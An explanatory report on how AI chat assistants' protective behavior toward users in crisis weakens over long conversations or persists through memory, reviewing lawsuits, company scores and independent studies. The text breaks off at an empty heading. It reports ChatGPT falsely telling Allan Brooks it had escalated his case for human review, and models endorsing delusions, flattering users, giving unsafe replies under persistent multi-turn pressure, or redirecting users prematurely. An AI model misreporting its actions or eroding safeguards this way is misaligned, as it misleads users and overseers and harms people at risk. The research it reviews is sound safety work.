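# How long an AI assistant's protective behavior lasts: weakening in long conversations and persistence through memory

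## How a chat assistant keeps or loses what it knows about a user

Protective behavior is whatever a chat assistant does differently when a user seems to be at risk. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude may withhold dangerous details, give a crisis line number, or ask how the person is doing. This extra care should begin when signs of danger appear and end at some later point, but it can end too soon or too late.

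Erosion is the weakening of protective behavior as a conversation gets longer. An assistant that gave out a crisis line number early in a chat may, a few hundred messages later, answer a question it would have declined at the start. Persistence is the opposite problem, in which protective behavior, or the saved note that prompts it, continues after the reason for it has passed. Both result from how assistants handle information about a user, which has little in common with human memory.

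### What the model reads before each reply

Every chat assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Conversations do not change the model, and it keeps nothing from one reply to the next. When a user sends a tenth message, the app also sends the nine earlier messages and their replies, and the model processes the whole conversation from the beginning before replying.

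*Using the Messages API*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests, so a programmer's software must send the full conversation history each time. That history can include replies Claude never gave, and the model will continue from them. *Conversation state*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers, but the model still has to process the earlier text, and the company bills that text as input again with each request.

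A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. (Some programmers' guides count a message and the reply to it as a single turn, so their numbers come out at half the size.)

The context window is the text a model can read when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from in training. The window has to hold the developer's instructions, every earlier turn, any files the user has added and the new reply. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Several of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so one night's conversation fits easily.

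A model can miss a user's warning sign even when the warning sign is still in the context window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the text in the window grows, and in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The problem can therefore affect more users than the few whose conversations overflow the window.

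Some conversations grow longer than the context window, and some developers keep the window small to reduce cost or improve quality. The app then has to cut the older turns, summarize them, or store them and retrieve passages that seem relevant.

The crudest method is to cut old messages. Some chat apps do this on a rolling basis, removing the oldest messages first. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a recipe for programmers that keeps only the last few turns, warns that earlier constraints and decisions can vanish abruptly once they pass the cutoff. If a user disclosed despair in the fifth message and the app cuts everything before the fiftieth, the model writes its next reply from text that no longer includes the disclosure.

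Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits in the context window. The model can write the summary itself, and the most recent turns can stay word for word. The instructions for the summary determine what survives, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own when the default ones drop something that a later turn needs. OpenAI's recipe includes sample instructions for a technical support assistant, with headings for the device, the steps tried and the current blockers, and a rule that the most recent update takes precedence. That rule is sensible for a broken laptop, but if a person writes at eleven that she does not want to live, and at midnight that she is fine, forget it, the summary could keep the midnight message and drop the earlier one. None of the headings has an obvious place for either message.

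A mistake in a summary also affects every later reply, because each one builds on that summary. Developers cannot always check for mistakes. For example, OpenAI encrypts the compacted text it returns to them and does not intend it for human readers.

Retrieving earlier messages leaves the originals intact. When a long chat in the Claude app approaches the context limit, Anthropic has Claude summarize the earlier messages but keeps the full history, which Claude can still consult. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how subscribers can also ask Claude to search their previous chats and bring relevant passages into the current one. But retrieval depends on a cue. If a user who expressed distress last night opens a new chat and asks a plain question about a medicine, Claude has no particular reason to look for the earlier conversation.

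### Where protection can live

An assistant's extra care for a user at risk can come from any of six sources, which vary widely in how long they last.

The most general protective behavior comes from the trained model. Developers such as Anthropic reward the model during training for responding appropriately to people in distress. The resulting habits apply to all users and contain no information about any individual. They last as long as the company keeps that model in service. A user who switches models partway through a chat, which the Claude app allows, gets the new model's habits.

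The developer also places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's first message in every chat. Anthropic publishes one version of its own, leaves others unpublished, and revises the text from time to time, according to its *System prompts*. A rule in the system prompt lasts until the developer rewrites it, which may be months and millions of chats later, but the caution it triggers for a particular user can be much shorter-lived. Under the instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published on the German edition of its site, Claude should respond to signs of disordered eating by giving no precise diet or exercise figures "anywhere else in the conversation". That caution ends when the user opens a new chat.

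The conversation text holds what the user wrote in the current chat and the assistant's careful replies. It lasts until the chat ends, or until truncation or compaction removes it.

A separate, usually smaller model called a classifier may also run alongside the chat model and label messages or conversations, for instance as showing suicide risk. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier detects this risk, the Claude app shows a banner with helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training. A classifier can run for as long as the chat is active, but each label describes only one message or part of a conversation. Unless the developer stores the label, its effect lasts about as long as the response it triggers, such as the banner.

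An assistant can keep such a record in stored memory. A memory note is a statement about the user that a model writes and can read in later conversations. It lasts until someone deletes it or the system revises it, which may be never. Deleting the chat it came from may not remove the note. Anthropic keeps it, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat. Anthropic does not store health topics by default, so its assistant would normally need the user's consent before saving a note about a crisis.

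Account settings are the most deliberate of the six. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults who use ChatGPT nominate someone it may notify if its automated systems and human reviewers find signs of a serious self-harm risk (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The nomination applies to every chat until the user or the contact withdraws it.

A reset is any event that returns the assistant to its default behavior toward a user. Most resets are partial because protection depends on information stored in several places. A new chat starts without the earlier conversation's text but keeps memory and settings. In an incognito chat in the Claude app, Claude also neither uses memory nor adds to it. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the user's saved preferences still apply there, so a health detail she once typed into them could still reach the model.

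### One user over three months

Ines is a hypothetical user with an ordinary account and memory turned on. On a Sunday night in the first week, she starts a chat about losing her job. Around the thirtieth turn, she writes that she would rather not wake up tomorrow. The assistant responds well by taking her seriously, asking whether she is safe right now and giving her a crisis line number. She keeps writing until two in the morning, and the conversation moves on to her sister, the rent and films the two of them liked as children. About two hundred turns after her disclosure, she asks for the maximum dose of a medicine she has at home.

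If the assistant protects her too little, it gives her the figure as it would give it to anyone. This erosion can happen while her earlier sentence is still in the context window, or after compaction has reduced it to something like "user is stressed about work". The assistant could also protect her too much that night. It might repeat the crisis number at the end of every reply until she stops noticing it, refuse to talk about films, or end the conversation and leave her alone when company was helping her.

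On Monday, Ines opens a new chat and asks the question about the medicine again, in one line. Most people who send that line have a headache or a sick child. Sunday's conversation is no longer in the context window, and the model is certain to have only its training and the system prompt, neither of which contains anything about Ines. If it answers her as it would a stranger, it gives her too little protection, about twelve hours after the worst night of her year. OpenAI built safety summaries, which are short temporary notes about earlier safety-relevant context, for cases like this. The reasoning in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) is that a request can look ordinary alone but carry a different meaning after signs of distress.

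Too much protection on Monday would be easiest to see if she had asked for something unrelated, such as help with an email to her landlord. The assistant might start by bringing up Sunday, or refuse to help with the email until she confirms that she is safe. She may have opened a new chat to get away from the old one.

By week ten Ines has seen a doctor, sleeps better and has found a vacancy she likes. She asks for help with a cover letter. If a note from the first week is still in memory, perhaps undated and in the present tense ("user is having suicidal thoughts"), the assistant may steer her toward a less demanding job, end its reply with a crisis line, or mention a difficult spring in a letter meant for an employer. These are all examples of protective behavior persisting. Too little protection is harder to detect at this point, because a cover letter carries no risk and the default behavior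 is the right one. It would show only if Ines gave a new sign of risk and the assistant missed it. For example, she might write in the draft that there is hardly any point because she won't be around for the interview, and the assistant might only correct the grammar.

What the assistant knows at each of these points depends on where the information was stored. It could use the conversation text for half a day, until she opened a new chat. It can use a memory note until she finds and deletes it, and she may not know the note exists. Neither length of time is related to how long a person in her position stays in danger.

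Should an assistant go on treating Ines differently after that Sunday until she closes the chat, for some weeks, or until she asks it to stop? If time alone should not end the extra care, some event has to, and it is unclear which events a program could recognize and trust. A user who says she is fine may be fine, or she may have learned which words stop the program from showing the crisis number. The lasting record can also affect what she tells the program. In week ten, she learns from a sentence in a reply about a cover letter that the program still has a record of that night. She might be glad that something kept track, or she might decide to say less to it from then on, including on the next night she needs help.

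## What developers have said about safeguards in long conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI said in a post that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in "common, short exchanges". As a conversation gets longer, the company wrote, parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

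"Degrade" is a loose word here, because the trained model does not change during a conversation. If the same user opened a new chat and mentioned the same intent, they would probably get the hotline again. In a long chat, the training has less influence on the next reply because that reply has to follow from hundreds of earlier messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or at what length it began. It said it was strengthening its safeguards for long chats and was also researching how a model could respond appropriately to someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. Its safety summaries of May 2026 are meant to address this second problem.

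### The Raine lawsuit and the Brooks transcripts

The same day, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death (Fortune, 2025), and they argue from his chat logs that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI's post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name him. The company denies the allegations and attributes the harm to his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which in late 2026 listed the case among a growing number against OpenAI.

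PolitiFact reported that OpenAI has also argued that Adam showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The earlier risk factors may well matter in court. The argument about the terms seems odd given the August post, in which OpenAI describes what it trains ChatGPT to do when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves.

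Much of the litigation concerns GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. In October 2026, Digital Trends reported at least 13 lawsuits over it and cautioned that the reported links do not establish that the chatbot caused each death. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision said the company did so partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima.

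Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts are unusual evidence because an outsider has gone through the whole conversation, whereas chat logs in lawsuits reach the public as excerpts chosen by lawyers. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he could not die. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed the chats with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). They run to over a million words, and he found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Because Adler analyzed the transcripts afterward, his finding shows what the tools could detect but does not establish that anyone at OpenAI was running them on the chats at the time.

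When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later said it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether an automatic flag exists. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored.

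Brooks's crisis involved a delusion rather than suicide, but it illustrates how protection can fail when its parts are not connected. A classifier that can recognize a dangerous conversation does not help the user if the label reaches neither the chat model nor a member of staff. Because this is a single, extreme case, it does not show how often this happens in long conversations.

### What the companies measured

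OpenAI published its first figures on long conversations two months after the August post, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The post describes an October 3 update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored the updated model 91% compliant with the behavior OpenAI wants, against 77% for the previous version. For long conversations, the company built a separate test set based on real-world scenarios, choosing those in which a model was more likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set.

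The model did better in long conversations than in general, probably because the two sets test different things rather than because its safeguards strengthen as conversations get longer. In the long conversations, the user wants instructions for self-harm, and the model passes by not supplying them. The general set measures compliance with a longer list of desired behaviors, so the model has more ways to fall short. OpenAI's text does not define "reliability" or give the number and length of the long conversations.

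Even the general score for self-harm conversations differs between the post and another document that OpenAI released the same day. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which adds to the safety report published with the model, splits self-harm into two categories. Between the older and newer GPT-5, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% in those about instructions. The post gives the older model 77%, which is lower than both of its scores in the addendum, although the two documents agree, apart from rounding, on psychosis and emotional reliance. Depending on the score used, the older GPT-5 failed between 13% and 23% of the time, on conversations that OpenAI had picked because they were hard.

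Anthropic reported three kinds of test in December 2025, all run without the system prompt to measure the trained model alone. In the first, the model answers a single message that carries a clear risk. In the second, a multi-turn test, the user gradually reveals more over a longer conversation. In the third, called prefilling, newer models continue from the middle of real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Users had shared these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button. Changing course is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

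| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilling | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1, the oldest of these models, scored 97% on the single-turn test and 56% on the multi-turn test. Erosion probably explains some of the drop, but Anthropic also marks the multi-turn test more strictly. The model has to ask clarifying questions, offer resources "without being overbearing", and avoid refusing too much as well as revealing too much. A model could lose marks for mentioning the helpline in every reply, which is the opposite of erosion. To isolate erosion, a tester would have to give the same model the same request at message two and again at message two hundred, and Anthropic did not report such a comparison.

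The tests can't be ranked by difficulty from these scores either. Anthropic calls prefilling the harder test, yet Opus 4.5 did better on it than in ordinary multi-turn conversations, while Sonnet 4.5 did worse. Comparing models on the same test is safer. The prefilling score rose from 36% to 91% in one generation of Anthropic's largest models.

The models recovered less often when Anthropic ran the same kind of test on conversations in which Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to a degree that users could find excessive. Brooks's month with ChatGPT was much more like the conversations in this test than those in the self-harm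 test.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing its method. In November 2025 its tests still mostly used very long conversations that it had seeded with bad replies from past models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). This approach resembles Anthropic's prefilling, and OpenAI graded only the model's final reply. By August 2026 OpenAI had added a test in which an adversarial simulated user reacts to whatever the model writes, so each run differs. A grader checks every reply, and the result is a safe-response rate, the share of replies rated safe.

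OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's models, reports a regression in simulated self-harm conversations that an older type of test did not detect. The rate of safe responses in these simulations had risen from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, but it fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced that model for paying users. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant. On the older test, which grades one final reply to a fixed conversation, the June update scored 93.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%, which is no real difference.

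OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and that it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity. The live result offers only limited reassurance, because a trial of that kind could easily miss a modest rise in bad replies. OpenAI had warned in its November 2025 card that such trials have "wide error bars", because dangerous conversations are so rare and the trials relatively small. On the other hand, OpenAI runs the offline tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so the product may well have done better than 90%.

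The newest figures, which Digital Trends reported in October 2026, are higher. OpenAI said its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of replies during extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends did not name the models, and neither number matches a self-harm score in the August card, so OpenAI was presumably citing later models or a revised test.

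The score on a related test has also fallen since. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on October 29 to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Its score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's newest mental-health test, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about one point. MentalHealthBench covers everyday worries as well as emergencies and was not designed to measure whether safeguards weaken in long conversations. Still, a safety score applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and OpenAI can replace that version within weeks for reasons unrelated to crisis care.

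### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI repeatedly warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it builds the tests around cases its models were getting wrong. A 9% failure rate on such a test therefore does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of users in crisis. For the same reason, a rising score may partly reflect training aimed at known failures, and the tests miss failures that nobody has collected yet.

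A safe-response rate also measures the share of safe replies, which can be much higher than the share of conversations with no unsafe reply. If each reply in a twenty-reply conversation were safe 99% of the time and failures were independent, about 82% of conversations would contain no unsafe reply. At 96.7% the figure would be 51%, and at 90.1% it would be 12%. The true shares are probably higher, because a model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so failures probably cluster in fewer conversations. The average also doesn't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. A model that gives eighteen safe replies and then two unsafe ones has a 90% rate, and so does a model that gives the two unsafe replies first. OpenAI publishes the average without the position of the failures.

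In most of OpenAI's tests, a language model grades the replies using the company's own definition of a good reply. For MentalHealthBench, the grader was GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists helped write that test's criteria, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation.

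Human graders would not settle the matter completely, because they also disagree. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI's October 2025 post agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A score of 91% therefore means that 91% of replies conformed to OpenAI's guidelines as its grader applied them, not that clinicians would all accept those replies. The clinicians' ratings do indicate improvement, since they found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, likewise found in August 2026 that newer models from several companies respond much better to users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggle with fiction and roleplay about suicide.

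An average score on a broad test can hide failures in the most serious cases. HealthBench, an older OpenAI test, contains 5,000 health conversations, and *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 of them as mental health conversations. About fifteen of those (4.5%) involved a suicidal crisis. A model could handle all fifteen badly and its overall score would barely change.

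These are also tests of a model, while users get a product with filters, banners and alerts around it. Those extra layers should help if they activate. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes an October 2026 dispute over whether they do. Testers from the watchdog Common Sense Media posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and held conversations, some an hour long, about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide. The accounts registered to their supposed parents received only a handful of alerts. Clinical reviewers considered much of the crisis content sound, but many conversations that should have led to a referral did not. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls had finished activating. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a California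 law named after Adam Raine that OpenAI endorsed and that will apply from July 2027. The testers concluded that ChatGPT did not meet the law's requirements on crisis referrals, parental alerts and checking users' ages.

Small failure rates matter because so many people use these assistants. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put OpenAI's weekly users at more than one billion. If the share has held, that is about 1.5 million people a week, and an unsafe reply to one in a hundred of them would affect 15,000 people. The 0.15% is uncertain because a detector for something so rare will either miss real cases or pick up many false ones.

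Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of those failure rates is closer to the truth. The company estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65%, but did not publish the starting rate.

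## Independent tests of safety over long conversations

Researchers outside the companies cannot see users' live conversations, but they can take a model through a long test conversation, score every reply and publish the points at which the bad replies occur. OpenAI's averages do not show this. Several groups have run such tests since 2025. In some, safety drops sharply as the conversation grows. In others it drops a little, or only for certain models, and a few models become more careful. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who plays the user, who judges the replies and how long the conversation runs.

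### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026) report the steepest decline, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Every conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician, such as dosing, and the other about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request whatever the answer. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

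For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis had each side write two alternative messages at each of its turns and followed all 2,048 resulting paths. They did this ten times. Long conversations have too many branches to follow them all, so for those they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request. They count the opening request as depth 0 and each later message as one step deeper, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

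| Share of replies labeled safe | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline under this kind of pressure happens early, with at least two-thirds of it in every row occurring by the sixth reply. The decline over the next 45 replies is another 16 to 23 percentage points.

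The simulated user's messages also became milder. After depth 30 or 40, the classifier rated around half or more of them safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis infer that the assistant's replies depend on the earlier conversation, including its own concessions, as well as on the latest message. They add that Llama Guard may miss harmful requests that are worded indirectly. They do not claim that length alone causes the decline, because turns, user messages and the model's earlier replies accumulate together. Their conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so many of the late failures come from a model that had already failed.

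The simulated user asks for one thing for fifty turns, while Ines asked about a medicine once, after two hundred turns about other things. A person in distress may well repeat a question after a refusal, but she usually hasn't come to the chat to get around one. Neither of the requests tested concerned suicide. The models are also small enough for researchers to run on their own machines, without the filters and crisis banners of a commercial assistant. The percentages are evidence that a model's safety in its first reply can collapse when the user persists, but they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude fails someone in crisis.

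In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with the same fifty simulated mental health patients. Each patient had a life history, a psychological weak point and a plan for slowly raising the pressure over as many as 20 rounds of message and reply. In one mode the patient followed the plan regardless of the replies, and in the other the patient adapted, pressing wherever the model had just become less firm.

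With the fixed plan, 87.3% of conversations contained a breach, and the first came in round 9.21 on average. With the adaptive patient, 88% contained a breach, but the first came in round 4.64 on average. The models, patients and maximum length were the same in both cases, so the user's behavior alone made the first breach come about twice as early.

A filter that searches for dangerous content would miss most of these breaches. About half were promises of certainty, such as telling a frightened person that she will definitely be fine. Cheng and colleagues count this as harm because repeated reassurance can feed the cycle of checking and avoidance in panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In others, the model took on a professional's role. One patient, a newly sober 29-year-old father who distrusted the health system, wanted a private sponsor. Gemini agreed to strict, confidential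 nightly check-ins, which it had no means of guaranteeing. Replies that condoned self-harm were rare.

The study's design cannot really establish the erosion its title suggests. Each conversation stopped at the first breach, so nobody knows whether the model would have recovered or got worse. A model with a constant one-in-ten chance of overstepping at every reply would also fail in about 88% of twenty-reply conversations, with the first failure coming around the seventh reply on average. Conversations with the fixed-plan patients took a little longer to reach a breach, probably because they began with everyday topics. GPT-5.2 also wrote the patients, played them and judged the replies. The researchers checked the logs for 20 of the patients by hand, but a blind spot in GPT-5.2 would affect all three jobs.

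### Replaying real cases

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs instead of simulated users. The logs came from people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. Allan Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants, and OpenAI and Google provided some of the funding. From the logs of 18 people, the researchers picked 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, each containing at least one of 16 chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm.

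The researchers gave a newer model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to score that reply. For the user's next message they returned to the original transcript, so the tested model's replies never influenced what followed. In earlier validation, the scoring method agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

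To test the effect of conversation length, the researchers placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the selected stretch. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The detailed length results are for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. Length still had an effect in a statistical model that also accounted for how often the chatbot had already shown each behavior. Every extra hundred messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of behaviors that suggest a personal relationship by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four.

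Conversation length had no detectable effect on helping users toward harm. On the standard test, GPT-5.4 never assisted self-harm. It spoke up less as conversations grew longer, but it kept refusing to assist. A test that checks only for dangerous instructions would have missed this change.

The 11-point rise deserves some caution, partly because it comes from only six people's conversations. For each length, Moore and colleagues kept only conversations with enough earlier messages, so the short and long figures may come partly from different conversations. They also scored every reply in a selected stretch, so even perfect protection might not score 100%. A model that urged someone to seek help and then spent three replies listening could lose marks for the listening, while one that repeated the hotline each time would do well.

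Differences between models were larger than the effect of length. Without the extra messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of scored replies, against 47.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, 30.0% for GPT-4o and 5.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Newer versions did not reliably do better.

The replay may also make the models look safer than they are in real use. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on these conversations, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behavior, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written. Some of that gap is inevitable because the researchers deliberately selected bad stretches of conversation. The rest may come from what the replay lacked, including ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other chats.

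Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, also began with real cases but used them as templates. They used GPT-5 to vary the age, gender and income of the person in 18 documented cases involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, which produced 2,160 scenarios. They ran each scenario with four models, for 8,640 conversations averaging about 18 exchanges. Of the replies that GPT-5-mini classified, it rated 37% as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as making no difference.

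The simulated users became sicker as the conversation advanced, following clinical models of how each condition develops, so any worsening in later replies could come from the harder situation rather than the length of the chat. By design, the judge saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so that it would assess each reply independently. It therefore could not notice if a model expressed concern at the third message and dropped the subject by the fifteenth. The 37% describes how these four models handled hard cases, but it is weak evidence about whether their protective behavior weakens over a conversation.

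Using a different judge could change other results too. For example, Llama Guard would probably classify a warm promise that everything will be fine as safe, while Cheng and colleagues' judge would count it as a breach.

### Models that become more careful

A sign of danger late in a conversation usually comes with more context than the same sign in a first message, so a good assistant should be more careful at message one hundred than at message one. Some models become more careful as a conversation goes on.

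For *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models the same conversation history. One of the researchers had created it by playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in the ordinary ChatGPT app. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence. The researchers tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, and human raters scored the replies for risk and safety. 404 Media reported that the team had decided in advance what would count as a failure in each scenario, such as confirming that the user's reflection was a malevolent entity.

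GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier and tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer, and the same history led them to intervene more strongly. They often drew on the relationship established in the transcript, taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change.

The full history was about 30,000 tokens, well within the context window of all five models, so the riskier models got worse even with the whole conversation available to them. Testing only the first message would have understated the danger of the riskier models and missed the safer models' strongest responses. However, the test used only one invented user with one delusion, and every model continued from replies written by GPT-5.0. Claude might never have let a conversation reach that point, so the test measures recovery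 better than it measures how Claude behaves over its own long chats.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and isolated man. He starts with an ordinary question about privacy and gradually moves toward believing that a coordinated campaign is targeting him. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical framing, in which the model consistently treats his beliefs as a possible health problem.

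Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 reached a clinical framing on days 5 and 6, stabilized by day 10 and mostly kept it. Six models did so only from day 21 onward. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The contrast between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, consecutive versions from the same company, suggests that developers can greatly improve this behavior. It also fits Transluce's finding that newer models respond better to users in obvious crisis.

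Models that recognized the man's delusion did not always protect him. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on describing his condition in clinical terms, but it never advised him to step away from the chatbot, which had become part of his delusion. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggested professional help on the third day, then dropped the subject while his condition worsened. OpenAI described a similar pattern in August 2025, in which a model suggests a hotline early on but later stops protecting the user.

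By contrast, on day 3 Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the man to stop using the chatbot, after he reported a bad night's sleep and worries about being watched through his devices. It repeated this kind of advice on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call this premature, since someone with early and perhaps passing symptoms may need reassurance and help testing his beliefs before a referral will help. If he follows the advice and leaves, the assistant may not be able to help him later in the month.

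The man's messages followed a fixed script, so he never reacted to what the models wrote, and each model had only one conversation. The four students agreed poorly on which replies told the man to disengage (0.17 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), so one adjudicator recoded them under a stricter definition.

In these studies, the situation worsens as the conversation gets longer, which makes the effect of length hard to separate. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) come closer to isolating it in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, though they measured factual accuracy rather than safety. They gave three small open-weight models 999 yes-or-no questions, each either alone or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The earlier turns were procedural filler, talk about a related topic or vague invented terms, or an attempt to push the model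 toward the wrong answer.

With filler, the closest test of length alone, all three models became more accurate as the conversation grew. The only combination of model and conversation type that got worse with length was Qwen2.5 in misleading conversations. It gave fewer correct answers and said "I don't know" less often, so it was more often confidently wrong. Under the same pressure, Phi-4-mini became both more accurate and more willing to abstain. These conversations lasted only 21 turns, and a model may treat a trivia question very differently from a disclosure of despair. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that every additional turn weakens a model regardless of content.

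### What a short test can miss

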